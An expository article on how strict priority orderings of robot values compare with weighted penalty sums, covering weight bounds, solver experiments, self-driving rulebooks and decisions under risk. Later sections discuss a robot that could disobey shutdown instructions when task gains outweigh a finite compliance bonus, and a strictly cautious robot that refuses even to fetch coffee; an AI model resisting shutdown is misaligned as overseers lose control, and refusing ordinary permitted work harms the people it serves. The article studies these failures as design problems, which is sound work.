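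Optimization researchers have used this condition for some time. *On Solving Boolean Multilevel Optimization Problems* (Argelich, Lynce and Marques-Silva, 2009) applies it to software updates on a computer. An update must not break the dependencies between programs. Subject to that, it should install what the user asked for, then keep what the user already had, and then install as few extra programs as possible. In the paper's small example, three possible extra programs have a weight of 1 each, one existing program has a weight of 4, one requested program has a weight of 8, and each dependency has a weight of 16. Each weight above 1 is more than the total of all the lower-priority weights, since 4 is more than 3, 8 is more than 3 + 4, and 16 is more than 3 + 4 + 8.

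Numbers that express a ranking can easily look like weights but fail the condition. Drechsler and Plump's priority numbers, which they intend only as an order, are an example. If a programmer used them in a penalty sum, an action that involved lying (50), breaching somebody's privacy (40) and overriding their autonomy (70) would get a penalty of 160. An action that endangered a life would get a penalty of 100, so the program would choose to endanger the life.

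### The smallest weights that work

Powers of ten are a simple way to get priority-preserving weights. If no level has more than nine values, weights of 100, 10 and 1 meet the condition. The digits of the penalty are then the violation profile, so a plan with the profile (1, 1, 0) has a penalty of 110. The smaller of two penalties is the one with the smaller digit at the first place where they differ, and the strict ordering compares profiles in the same way.

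Ten is more than a short level needs. The "digit" for level $j$ only has to run from 0 to $n_j$, so each weight on the next level up only has to be $1 + n_j$ times as large. The smallest whole-number weights are therefore

$$w_m = 1, \qquad w_k = \prod_{j>k} (1 + n_j).$$

To check this, start from the bottom. The lowest weight must be at least 1. Every other weight must exceed the total below it, and for whole numbers this means exceeding it by at least 1. Taking the smallest permitted number at each step gives $w_k = 1 + \sum_{j>k} n_j w_j$. Larger weights lower down would only push up the ones above, so no other whole-number weights can be smaller on any level. Marques-Silva, Argelich and colleagues (2011), in *Boolean lexicographic optimization*, use this recursion to turn ranked objectives into a single one. The product follows by comparing neighbouring levels:

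$$w_{k-1} = 1 + n_k w_k + \sum_{j>k} n_j w_j = n_k w_k + w_k = (1 + n_k)\, w_k.$$

The middle step works because 1 plus the remaining sum is $w_k$ itself.

| Values on levels 1, 2 and 3 | Weight on level 3 | Weight on level 2 | Weight on level 1 | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 > 2 and 6 > 3 + 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 > 3 and 12 > 8 + 3 |

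The upper row shows the hospital robot on a routine delivery. For an urgent delivery, with the goals ranked above annoyance, the smallest weights are 1 for an annoyance and 2 for each goal. A danger still weighs 6, because the top weight is the product of the same factors whatever the order of the lower levels. The number of values on level 1 does not affect any weight, since nothing ranks above them.

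These weights also give the lowest maximum penalty possible with whole-number scores from 0 up. Levels of 1, 1 and 2 values allow 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 different profiles, each of which needs a different score, and the penalties are the whole numbers from 0 to 11, one for each profile.

If every level has a single value, each factor is 2 and the weights are powers of two. With four levels, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a plan with the profile (1, 0, 1, 1) has a total penalty of 11, or 1011 in binary. A program can also search in this order without computing any weights. *Fast generation of lexicographic satisfiable assignments* (2016) describes an algorithm that does this by combining a solver for yes-or-no conditions with binary search. On average, it found a single solution 2.4 times faster than the best earlier algorithm.

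Marques-Silva and colleagues' version of the recursion is slightly more general because a level can have its own weights. It uses the largest penalty that a level can produce instead of the number of values on that level. In one of their examples, the top two objectives can each reach 3 and the bottom one can reach 1, so the multipliers are 8, 2 and 1.

A plain weighted sum can therefore also imitate the mixed rule of Kasenberg and colleagues, in which values trade off within a level but never between levels. The urgent-delivery weights on level 2 are 3, 1 and 5, so the penalty from that level is at most 9, and a danger weight of 10 keeps safety strictly first. A weight of 10 is enough because the weights within the level are whole numbers. If they were fractions, penalties on the upper level could differ by less than 1, and the multiplier would have to be larger.

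### How fast the weights grow

With $n$ values on each of $m$ levels, the top weight is $(1+n)^{m-1}$. It grows exponentially with the number of levels:

| Levels | 1 value on each | 3 values on each | 9 values on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
| 6 | 32 | 1,024 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 512 | 262,144 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 20 | 524,288 | about 275 billion | 10 billion billion |

Most programs store fractional numbers in double precision, which represents every whole number up to $2^{53}$ (about nine million billion) exactly. The largest possible penalty is one less than the number of profiles, so the arithmetic is exact as long as there are no more than $2^{53}$ profiles. That allows 53 levels with one value each, 26 levels with three, or 15 levels with nine.

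Adding a 54th level that contains one value makes the top weight $2^{53}$. A plan that violates both the most important value and the least important one should have a total penalty of $2^{53} + 1$, but the computer rounds this to $2^{53}$. The plan then ties with one that violates only the most important value, so the lowest level no longer works as a tie-breaker. Dividing all the weights by a large number wouldn't help, because the format keeps a limited number of digits wherever the decimal point is.

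A hand-written list like the hospital robot's is far below these limits. The limits matter more when a program generates the values, for example one for each nearby object or person, because a level with hundreds of values multiplies every weight above it by hundreds.

Large weights can make solvers fail before they cause arithmetic errors. Argelich and colleagues tested software updates on a Debian system with 826 packages already installed and up to 2,000 more. Some solvers failed on some of the updates because of the large weights. MiniMaxSat solved only one of eleven test problems in its standard form, but it solved all eleven when the program worked through the levels in turn and rescaled the weights to smaller numbers along the way. IncWMaxSatz, the fastest of the MaxSAT solvers they tried, solved the largest problem both ways, taking 46 seconds with the full weights and 7 seconds with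 the rescaled ones.

Another method avoids the large weights by applying the strict ordering to the search itself. The solver first finds the smallest possible number of violations on level 1, adds that number as a fixed requirement, then minimizes the violations on level 2, and so on down. Marques-Silva and colleagues call "exponentially large weights" the main drawback of a single weighted sum, and they compared the two approaches on 500 genetics problems with two ranked objectives. The solver Minisat+ failed on 496 problems in its default form and on 56 when it went level by level. But BSOLO got worse, from 456 failures to 500, so the benefit depends on the solver.

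The commercial solver CPLEX accepts weighted objectives, ranked objectives or a mixture, according to *Multi-Objective Optimization*, part of the documentation for the modelling program AIMMS. A designer who wants strict priorities can therefore state them directly instead of finding weights that imitate them.

### Weights that keep only some levels apart

A list of weights can meet the condition at only some levels. Marques-Silva and colleagues give the example of three groups with two, two and three conditions, and weights of 8, 2 and 1 per condition. One condition in the top group outweighs everything below it, by 8 to 7, but the three conditions in the bottom group together outweigh one in the middle group, by 3 to 2. These weights therefore give strict priority only to the top group.

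Marques-Silva and colleagues looked for this pattern in public collections of test problems for MaxSAT solvers. They found at least one strict boundary in 489 of 778 problems from 2008, about 63 percent, and in 214 of 265 new problems from 2009. They conclude that the people who wrote these problems were essentially using weights to express a ranking.

This is convincing for the software-package problems, which all met the full condition, but not for many of the others. A problem passes the test if even one boundary is strict, and when only one condition has the lightest weight, the boundary just above it is always strict because any heavier weight exceeds it. In one class of auction problems, over 95 percent passed, but in the typical case only one in forty of the different weights marked a strict boundary, so those weights mostly express trade-offs.

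Weights that look too small can also be large enough if some violations never occur together. Another example from *Boolean lexicographic optimization* has weights of 12, 3 and 1, with four conditions in the middle group and two in the bottom one. If every condition is counted, the top weight has to exceed 4 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 14. But if no solution can satisfy more than three of the middle four, two solutions can differ by at most three there, and 12 is enough because it exceeds 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11. Each weight only has to exceed the largest difference that can arise in the groups below it, which may be much less than the total of their weights.

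### Agreement on the chosen plan

An even wider range of weights works if the two rules only have to pick the same plan. Grandi and colleagues observe that, for a routine delivery far from the operating theatre, the only non-dominated plans are asking, sounding the horn or both, however the designer arranges the robot's values into levels. Positive weights give the same shortlist because they always rank asking above staying put. The two rules therefore choose the same plan whenever an annoyance weighs more than a delay. For the rules to rank all the plans identically, an annoyance would have to weigh more than both goals together.

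More generally, let $\mu$ be the profile of the plan that the strict ordering puts first. A rival plan that does worse on the deciding level $k$ can only make up for it by avoiding violations that the best plan commits on lower levels. It is therefore enough that

$$w_k > \sum_{j>k} \mu_j w_j \quad \text{for every } k.$$

This condition has the same form as the ranking condition, but it sums only the best plan's own violations instead of all possible ones. If the best plan violates nothing, the sum is zero and the robot will choose that plan with any positive weights. A robot with badly chosen positive weights will therefore choose the best plan until its values conflict, and tests in which it can satisfy all its values can't show whether the weights are right.

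The rescaling method of Argelich and colleagues uses the same idea. Once the solver has found the minimum number of conditions in a group that must fail, the program multiplies the weights of higher-priority groups by that number plus one, instead of by the group's full size plus one. A designer can't use this shortcut to set weights in advance, because it requires knowing the best plan's violations in every situation the robot will meet.

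Weights that are far too small to guarantee the right ranking can still work in practice. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) weights ranked objectives by powers of a base that should be "sufficiently large". A base of 2 guarantees the right ranking only if each objective is either 0 or 1, which is not generally true of the quantities in a schedule. Yet it produced the correct best schedule in all the test problems that the solver finished in time, though it could fail on others.

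Operations researchers, who call strict priorities "preemptive", were studying this kind of agreement in the 1980s. Sherali's *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982) is about how to characterize and compute suitable weights. Sherali and Soyster proved in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983) that for every linear problem with ranked objectives, some weights give the same set of best solutions. Roughly, this works because the permitted solutions of a linear problem form a region with flat sides. If there is a best solution at all, one can be found at a corner, and the weights have to distinguish only finitely many corners. The theorem covers amounts such as distances and times, but it guarantees agreement only on the best solutions, and the weights depend on the shape of the region. A new constraint creates new corners, which the old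 weights may not rank correctly.

### When the agreement breaks

The hospital robot near the theatre shows how easily weights can match the strict ordering by luck. Suppose the designer gives a danger a weight of 1 instead of 6 and leaves the other weights at 3, 1 and 1. These weights are not priority-preserving, because an annoyance now has three times the weight of a danger. But asking has a total penalty of 1, staying put 2, and sounding the horn 1 + 3 = 4, so the options rank as they do under the strict ordering. Even a danger weight of 0 would give this ranking, since the annoyance alone gives the horn a penalty of 3.

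This happens because, in Grandi and colleagues' model, only the horn is dangerous, and the horn always annoys people. Near the theatre, every plan therefore involves both danger and annoyance or neither, and the weight of the annoyance makes up for the inadequate weight of the danger. The error would show only if the robot had a plan with the profile (1, 0, 0), dangerous but not annoying, and it has none. This is why the proof that the condition is necessary had to assume that every profile can occur.

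Suppose the robot can also squeeze past the person silently, which is dangerous near the theatre but annoys nobody and causes no delay, so its profile is (1, 0, 0). With a danger weight of 1, squeezing past has the same penalty as asking, and the robot may do either. If the person is wearing headphones and asking is pointless, squeezing past has a penalty of 1 and waiting has a penalty of 2, so the robot squeezes past. Under the strict ordering, it would wait. The values and weights have not changed, and the robot's earlier decisions did not reveal the problem.

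The same error can occur with an urgent delivery, even without a new action. With the smallest weights for the lower levels, 2 for each goal and 1 for an annoyance, asking has a penalty of 2. If a danger has a weight of 1, sounding the horn near the theatre also has a penalty of 2. Because the penalties are equal, the robot might sound the horn there during an operation, which the strict ordering forbids.

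Priority-preserving weights still work when new actions are added, because they rank every possible profile correctly, including those that no current action produces. With a danger weight of 6, squeezing past has a penalty of 6, and the robot waits. But the weights can fail when new values are added. If the designer adds a third goal to level 3 of the routine list, such as "keep the blood cool", with a weight of 1, a plan that misses all three goals has a penalty of 3. This is the same as the penalty for a single annoyance, although the strict ordering still treats the annoyance as worse. The designer then has to raise the weight of an annoyance to 4 and the weight of a danger to 8. Under the strict ordering, the designer only has to add the goal to level 3. A designer who prefers weights can leave room for such additions from the start. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, the two lower levels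 can grow to nine values each before any weight has to change.

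## When can no fixed weights reproduce the strict ordering?

The proof that priority-preserving weights reproduce the strict ordering assumed count comparison and a finite list of values, each of which a plan violates at most once. Many robots don't fit these assumptions. A robot can annoy twenty people on one trip, a car can break the speed limit by a little or a lot, and a designer who uses inclusion comparison leaves some plans unranked on purpose. In each case, any fixed set of weights gets some pair of plans wrong.

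### Violations that repeat

Suppose the hospital robot counts every person it annoys. With weights of 6 for a danger and 3 for an annoyance, the weighted rule accepts a danger to avoid annoying three people, which the strict ordering forbids. If the weight of a danger is raised to 1,000, the two rules still disagree once there are 334 annoyances. In general, $N$ annoyances outweigh one danger when $N > w_1/w_2$. Such an $N$ exists for any two positive weights because any positive number, added to itself enough times, exceeds any other number (the Archimedean property).

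Whether repeated violations count separately depends on the model. Kasenberg and colleagues' shopping robot incurs one violation for each stolen item. Grandi, Lorini and Parker say that the ranked principles for unmanned aircraft can also count repeats. However, Dennis and colleagues' 2013 definition compares the sets of concerns that two plans violate, and a set contains each concern only once.

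Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe the same problem for a robot that should obey shutdown instructions. They score each option by the value of the task the robot does, plus a bonus γ if it complies with the instruction. For a single task, γ only has to exceed the most that the robot could gain by disobeying. If that gain is at most 10, a bonus of 11 is enough. Over $k$ tasks the robot could gain $10k$, so the bonus has to exceed $10k$. No fixed bonus works if the number of tasks has no limit.

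Fixed weights work again if the number of violations is limited. Suppose no plan has more than 20 actions and each action annoys at most one person. The hospital robot's two goals still have a weight of 1 each, and each annoyance has a weight of 3. A danger then has to outweigh 20 annoyances and two missed goals, a total of 20 × 3 + 2 = 62, so a weight of 63 is enough. The condition is the same as before, with the largest possible number of violations in place of the number of values.

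Even without a limit, a single number can still express the strict ordering, as long as it doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Let $d$ be the number of dangers and $a$ the number of annoyances, and score each plan by

$$d + \frac{a}{1+a}.$$

The first annoyance adds 1/2, the second adds 1/6 and the third adds 1/12. Their total stays below 1 however many there are, so they never outweigh a danger, but each one still makes the score worse. Repeated violations therefore rule out only a fixed weight per violation.

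### Violations that come in degrees

Yes-or-no values work poorly for a self-driving car. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) give the example of a 45 km/h speed limit in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. If the rule is "never exceed the limit", a car that has to exceed it for a moment has no further reason to slow down. They suggest measuring how long the car is above the limit, possibly multiplied by how far above it gets. For collisions with people, they measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes.

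Suppose the energy of a collision is on level 1, with a weight of 1,000 per joule, and speeding is on level 2, with a weight of 1 per second. Plan A transfers a thousandth of a joule less than plan B but involves two more seconds of speeding. The strict ordering ranks A above B, but the weighted rule ranks B above A because A's penalty is 1 point lower for energy and 2 points higher for speeding. A larger weight for energy would correct the ranking of this pair, but the rule would still misrank pairs with a small enough difference in energy. This can happen even if the car never speeds for more than two seconds, so a limit on the lower level is no longer enough on its own.

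A more complicated formula doesn't help either. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent the lexicographic order on the plane. To prove this, write $(x, y)$ for a plan with violation $x$ on level 1 and $y$ on level 2, and suppose that a function $f$ gives better plans lower numbers.

1. For every $x$, the plan $(x, 0)$ is better than $(x, 1)$, so $f(x,0) < f(x,1)$. There is a gap between these two numbers. Call it the interval $I_x$.
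2. If $x < x'$, then $(x, 1)$ is better than $(x', 0)$, because level 1 decides. Hence $f(x,1) < f(x',0)$, and the whole of $I_x$ lies below $I_{x'}$. No two of the intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a rational number, which is a fraction of two whole numbers. Pick one from each. Since the intervals don't overlap, different values of $x$ get different rational numbers.
4. This would match every real number $x$ with a rational number of its own. But the rational numbers can be arranged in a numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers can't. So there is no such function $f$.

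The proof uses only two values of $y$, and it still works if $x$ is limited to values from 0 to 1. So no score can reproduce the strict ordering when a graded level ranks above even a single yes-or-no value. The lowest level can be graded without causing this problem, as long as its degrees have an upper limit, because no level below it breaks ties between them.

### What makes weights work again

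The proof depends on differences on level 1 that can be as small as you like. Suppose instead that differences on level $k$ are either zero or at least $\delta_k$, and that two plans can differ by at most $R_k$ there. The weighted rule then gives the same ranking as the strict ordering if, for every level $k$ above the lowest,

$$w_k\,\delta_k > \sum_{j>k} w_j R_j.$$

The left-hand side is the least that a plan can lose by doing worse on level $k$, and the right-hand side is the most it can gain back on the lower levels. With yes-or-no values, $\delta_k$ is 1 and $R_j$ is the number of values on level $j$, which gives the earlier condition.

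Debreu's theorem applies even to bounded scales if the upper level has no smallest difference. And if the lower levels have no bound, enough minor violations can outweigh a serious one, whatever the weights. For example, a robot might record time spent dangerously close to people in tenths of a second and never deliver more than 600 seconds late. If each second of delay has a weight of 1, each second of danger needs a weight of more than 600 / 0.1 = 6,000. Recording hundredths of a second would raise this threshold to 60,000.

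Rounding has to use fixed steps. It may seem simpler to treat two plans as tied on level 1 whenever they differ by less than a tenth of a second, but this can produce a cycle:

| Plan | Seconds of danger | Minutes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.06 | 2 |
| C | 0.12 | 1 |

A and B tie on danger, so B wins on delay. C beats B for the same reason. But A and C differ on danger by more than a tenth of a second, so A beats C, and each plan loses to another. Rounding each figure to the nearest tenth avoids this, because B and C then both count as 0.1 and A is best. However, two nearly identical plans can then fall on different sides of a rounding boundary.

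If the robot only chooses from a fixed, finite list of plans, suitable weights always exist. The designer can calculate them by putting the smallest nonzero difference and the largest difference on each level into the condition. If a new plan introduces a smaller nonzero difference, the designer has to recalculate the weights.

### Plans that a sum cannot leave unranked

Inclusion comparison is a problem for a different reason, because it can leave two plans incomparable. A weighted sum gives every plan a number, so it always ranks one plan above the other or ties them.

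Giving incomparable plans the same total leads to a contradiction. Suppose the childcare robot has one toy and its lowest-ranked value is "leave the floor tidy." It has three plans: give the toy to Adam and leave the floor tidy, give it to Adam and leave a mess, or give it to Beth. Under inclusion comparison, giving the toy to Beth is incomparable with both of the other plans. If incomparable plans had equal totals, both plans that give the toy to Adam would have the same total as the plan that gives it to Beth, and therefore the same total as each other. But the tidy plan is strictly better than the messy one, so it must have a lower total.

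It also fails to treat plans as incomparable when their totals differ by at most some margin $t$, and otherwise to count the plan with the lower total as better. Suppose Beth's plan also comes in a tidy and a messy version. Each child's tidy plan is better than the same child's messy plan, and any plan for Adam is incomparable with any plan for Beth. Adam's messy total is then at most $t$ above Beth's tidy total, while Beth's messy total is more than $t$ above it, so Adam's messy total is lower than Beth's. The same argument with the names swapped shows that Beth's messy total is lower than Adam's, which is a contradiction.

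At least for yes-or-no values, fixed weights can still guarantee that the plan with the lowest total is non-dominated. This holds whenever each value weighs more than all the values on lower levels combined, even if values on the same level have different weights. The reason is the same as for count comparison. If plan P is strictly better than plan Q by inclusion, Q's extra violation on the deciding level adds more to its total than any violations on lower levels can add to P's, so Q's total can't be the lowest.

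Conversely, every non-dominated plan Q has the lowest total under some weights of this kind. To find such weights, we can split each level into the values that Q satisfies and the values that it violates, rank the first group just above the second, and make each value outweigh everything in the groups below it combined. A rival plan that satisfies the same values as Q has the same total. Any other rival differs from Q on some level. On the first such level, the rival must violate some value that Q satisfies, because it isn't strictly better than Q. That value is in the heavier group, so it outweighs every violation that could make Q worse on that level or below, and the rival's total is higher.

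For example, sounding the horn breaks one of the hospital robot's three courtesies, the one about annoyance. The detour breaks the other two, about wards and doorways, and also fails a goal by making the blood late. If each courtesy weighs 3 and each goal weighs 1, the horn's penalty is 3 and the detour's is 7, so the robot sounds the horn. If annoyance weighs 9 instead, the horn's penalty is 9 and the robot takes the detour. Both sets of weights keep courtesy strictly above the goals, and a danger can be made heavy enough to outweigh either set. A designer who picks one set therefore chooses between two plans that the inclusion ordering doesn't rank.

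The same argument, applied to two plans, shows that one is strictly better than the other under inclusion comparison if and only if it has the lower total under *all* weights of this kind. Two plans are incomparable when each has the lower total under some of these weights.

With graded violations, only half of the result holds. Suppose two values of equal rank are measured on scales, and three plans violate them by (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). None of the plans is at least as good as another on both scales. Yet the compromise plan, (6, 6), never has the lowest weighted sum. Its total is $6(w_1 + w_2)$, while the lower of the other two totals is at most their average, $5(w_1 + w_2)$. A designer therefore can't get the robot to consider such compromises by adjusting the weights.

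Incomparability also makes it harder for a robot to learn what people prefer. Benavoli and colleagues model a person who judges options by two standards and has to pick one of two options even when the standards disagree. The person weighs the standards against each other, but the weights vary a little from one occasion to the next, so the choice sometimes reverses. A program that expects a single consistent score treats these reversals as errors. In their model, a robot that treats its estimate of the person's preferences as certain then never finds it best to defer to that person. They conclude that people who supply such training data should be allowed to answer that two options are incomparable.

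### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Censi and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy define a rulebook as a set of rules, each of which measures how badly a possible course of events violates it, together with a ranking that may leave some pairs of rules unranked. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it violates less. If the rules form a single ranked list, this is the strict priority ordering with amounts of violation in place of counts.

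In one rulebook example, an obstacle blocks the car's lane. The car can stop behind it (a), squeeze past within the lane (b), or cross the lane boundary by a shorter or a longer route (c and d). "Don't get blocked" is the most important rule and "keep the path short" the least important. "Keep clear of obstacles" and "stay in the lane" are between them, but neither is ranked above the other. Under these rules, stopping is the worst option and c ranks above d, but b isn't ranked against either of them. If the designer later ranks lane-keeping above clearance, the order becomes b, c, d, a, while the opposite ranking gives c, d, b, a.

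Censi and colleagues treat the gaps as an advantage, because regulators can fix the important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. They prove that three changes never reverse a strict preference the rulebook already contains: adding a priority between two rules, adding a new rule below all the others, and merging rules of equal rank into one. Developers use these changes to fill the gaps until the car's planner has a complete order.

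The third change allows weights again. A designer may merge two rules of equal rank by adding their violations with positive weights, or by using any other function that increases with both violations. Some of these functions select compromises like (6, 6) that no weighted sum would. For example, the sum of the squares is 72 for the compromise and 100 for each of the lopsided plans, so minimizing it selects the compromise.

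### Approximating the ranking with one cost function

A rulebook ranks trajectories once a planner has produced them, but many planners search for a trajectory by lowering a single cost step by step. Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli (2024), in *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore turn a fully ranked rulebook into such a cost. With $N$ rules, numbered from 0 for the most important, a trajectory $x$ that violates rule $i$ by $r_i(x)$ has the cost

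$$f(x,\lambda) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \lambda^{N-i}\, r_i(x).$$

With five rules, the weights are $\lambda^5$, $\lambda^4$, $\lambda^3$, $\lambda^2$ and $\lambda$. The planner raises λ as it searches, so the more important rules gradually outweigh the others.

The proof that this cost approaches the strict ordering has a gap. It counts $x$ as preferred to $y$ if the ratio of their costs stays below 1 as λ grows without limit. But suppose both trajectories hit a pedestrian equally hard and differ only in how far they leave the lane. The shared collision term grows faster than the rest, so the ratio tends to 1, as it would for a tie. Using the difference between the costs instead avoids this problem. Once λ is large enough, the sign of the difference depends only on the most important rule on which the trajectories differ, so every pair of trajectories has some λ beyond which the cost ranks it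 correctly. However, no single λ is guaranteed to work for all pairs, because pairs with smaller and smaller differences need larger and larger values.

Penlington and colleagues respond to Debreu's theorem by arguing that computers have limited precision, so a car never deals with all the real numbers. This removes the obstacle in principle, but it doesn't make the weights usable. In double precision, neighbouring numbers just below 1 differ by about $10^{-16}$. If the lower level ranges from 0 to 1, a weight has to be around $10^{16}$ for such a difference to outweigh it, and at that size rounding erases the lower level, as it did with the list of 54 levels. Penlington and colleagues admit that a workable λ may not exist and assume one for their purposes.

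They also aim for less than full agreement with the strict ordering. They look for a trajectory whose most serious broken rule is as far down the list as possible, whatever happens with the rules below it. They propose two algorithms. The first solves the whole problem for one value of λ, raises λ, and solves it again. The second raises λ during the search, which takes less computation but may end further from the best trajectory.

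They tested both in simulation with five rules: avoid collisions, stay in lanes that run in the car's direction, keep to 50 km/h, stay in the middle of the lane, and make progress. The car planned 1.5 seconds ahead in half-second steps. In the first scenario, a pedestrian steps into the road and freezes.

| Situation | What the ranking requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 50 km/h, too close to stop | Go round the pedestrian through the oncoming lane, then return | Both algorithms did so |
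| Car at 18 km/h, able to stop | Stop in the lane | Both algorithms did so |
| Car in the oncoming lane after overtaking | Return to its own lane, although this means leaving the middle of a lane | Both algorithms did so; an earlier cost function kept the car going straight |

The three scenarios show that a finite λ can work and that the choice of cost function matters, but not how often a finite λ would fail in ordinary traffic. In both versions of the first scenario, the car also drove closer to the pedestrian under the first algorithm than under the second. Penlington and colleagues expected this, since the first algorithm follows the ranking more exactly, and the ranking doesn't favor leaving more room once the car keeps the required safety distance.

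### Infinite weights

If any finite weight can be outweighed, a designer might try an infinite one. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hospital care robot that adds up the strength of the reasons for each action. Each reason's strength depends partly on the weight of the principle behind it. With finite weights, enough low-ranked principles can outweigh a high-ranked one. Baum, Hermanns and Speith consider this acceptable in some settings, but note that the weight of a principle that must always prevail "might need to be infinite".

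Giving danger a weight of ∞ doesn't work, because one danger with one annoyance, one danger with fifty annoyances, and two dangers would all total ∞. The robot couldn't tell which of these plans is worse. Benavoli and colleagues find the same fault in an infinite bonus for obeying shutdown instructions. The robot would always obey, but it couldn't choose between tasks, because ∞ + 5 equals ∞ + 10.

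They propose keeping the two scores separate, in a list such as [obeys, value of the task], and comparing the lists entry by entry. The first entry always takes precedence, and the second still distinguishes good work from bad, however many tasks there are. They argue that safe AI requires utilities of this kind, which they call non-Archimedean because no number of small gains adds up to a large one. The argument depends on the number of tasks having no known limit. If a system shuts down for other reasons after at most a hundred tasks, and the gain from each task is bounded, a large enough finite bonus for obeying also ensures that obeying always takes precedence.

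The lists can also be written as sums. Let ω be a number larger than every ordinary number, and let a danger weigh $\omega^2$, an annoyance ω, and a missed goal 1. Sounding the horn near the theatre then has a penalty of $\omega^2 + \omega$, while fifty annoyances have a penalty of $50\omega$, which is less than $\omega^2$ alone. This also handles degrees, since even a thousandth of $\omega^2$ is larger than any ordinary multiple of ω. Debreu's theorem doesn't apply, because these totals are not real numbers. But the robot compares two totals by their coefficients of $\omega^2$, then their coefficients of ω, and then the rest, so this is the strict priority ordering in a different notation.

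Such sums still rank every pair of plans, so they can't express incomparability. They also need special software. Penlington and colleagues mention methods that calculate directly with infinite and infinitely small quantities, using a unit called grossone. So far, these methods handle only linear problems and problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers.

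## What happens when the robot is unsure what its actions will cause?

So far, we have assumed that the robot knows exactly what each plan will lead to, but a real hospital robot often has to guess. For example, a short cut may be empty nearly all the time, but occasionally a trolley comes round the corner. Two rules that rank every plan the same way when outcomes are certain can rank them differently once outcomes have probabilities.

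### A short cut that is usually safe

Suppose a person blocks the corridor during a routine blood delivery. The robot can ask the person to move, which will certainly make the blood late, or take a short cut, which will get the blood there on time but has a 10% chance of causing danger. The weights are still 6 for a danger, 3 for an annoyance and 1 for each goal.

The usual way to handle uncertainty with weighted penalties is to calculate each action's expected penalty by multiplying the penalty of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The short cut has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and asking has a penalty of 1, so the robot takes the short cut.

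A strict priority ordering can also use expected numbers of violations. The expected violation profile is (0.1, 0, 0) for the short cut and (0, 0, 1) for asking. Asking has fewer expected violations on level 1, so the robot asks. The two rules therefore give different answers, even though the weights are priority-preserving and reproduce the strict ordering whenever the outcomes are certain.

If the chance of danger is $p$, the weighted rule makes the robot take the short cut when $6p$ is below 1 and ask when it is above 1, so the threshold is a one in six chance of danger. In general, the threshold is the weight of a delay divided by the weight of a danger. Raising the danger weight from 6 to 6,000 doesn't change how the plans rank when their outcomes are certain, but under risk it lowers the threshold to one in 6,000. A designer who chose 6 because it was the smallest whole number that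 worked has also, perhaps without noticing, set the robot to accept a 16% chance of danger to avoid a delay.

No finite weight removes the disagreement entirely. Standard expected-utility theory assumes continuity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For the weighted robot, a one-in-six chance of danger is as bad as a certain delay. The strict ordering has no such gamble, because it counts any chance of danger as worse than the delay. Graded violations raise the same problem, since a probability can also be as small as you like.

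Fixed steps help here too. If the robot rounds every probability to a whole percentage, the smallest nonzero difference in expected violations on a level is 0.01. An annoyance must then weigh more than 2 / 0.01 = 200, say 201, and a danger must weigh more than (201 + 2) / 0.01 = 20,300. When outcomes were certain, a weight of 3 for an annoyance and 6 for a danger was enough.

### Any chance, however small

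A strict ordering makes the robot as cautious about a one-in-a-billion risk as about a 10% risk, where caution is easy to defend. Benavoli and colleagues, who favor strict priorities for shutdown instructions, raise this problem themselves. Driving always carries some chance of killing somebody, so a robot with "do not kill" at the top of its list might refuse to take the car to fetch a coffee.

How much the robot refuses to do depends on how the designer words the value. If the value is "the robot kills nobody", staying parked always has the lowest chance of a violation, so the robot wouldn't drive an ambulance either. If the value is "nobody dies", the patient's risk of dying also counts on level 1, and the robot can drive the ambulance when that saves more expected lives than it endangers. Fetching the coffee saves no lives, so the robot still won't do it.

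Benavoli and colleagues reply that the problem largely doesn't arise for the shutdown instruction, because what it requires is fairly clear and engineers can prepare for the consequences. When an autopilot shuts down, for example, a qualified pilot can take over, and if there is no human operator, the system can enter a fail-safe state. They think strict priorities are harder to apply elsewhere but that similar infrastructure could still make it possible. This is a good argument for putting shutdown first, but it doesn't explain how a robot under strict priorities could drive to get coffee, because no fail-safe state makes driving free of risk.

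Philosophers have debated the same problem for moral theories that absolutely forbid some acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) imagine a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. Nobody knows for sure whether he is doing it on purpose, and the only way to save the ten is to shoot him. If shooting is forbidden whenever there is any chance that he is innocent, the ten will almost always die, because nobody can be certain of a stranger's intentions.

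Michael Huemer extended the criticism to all strict priorities in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010). If a priority applies only to violations that are certain, it hardly ever matters. If it applies to every possible violation, it becomes absurdly demanding. If it applies only above some probability of violation, it can permit each of two actions but forbid doing both.

Benavoli and colleagues define one requirement as lexically prior to another if we must uphold it however many violations of the other this causes. A defender of strict priority can point out that this definition compares numbers of violations, not their probabilities, so someone can accept it and still ask how likely a violation must be before it counts. The most natural answer is to set a cut-off, and most of the dispute is about that cut-off.

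### Ignoring chances below a threshold

Suppose the rule permits shooting a skier when the chance that he is innocent is below 5%. Two skiers on separate slopes are each about to bury ten people, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits each shot on its own. But if the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so the rule forbids shooting both. Smith and Jackson use a case like this to argue against the threshold view.

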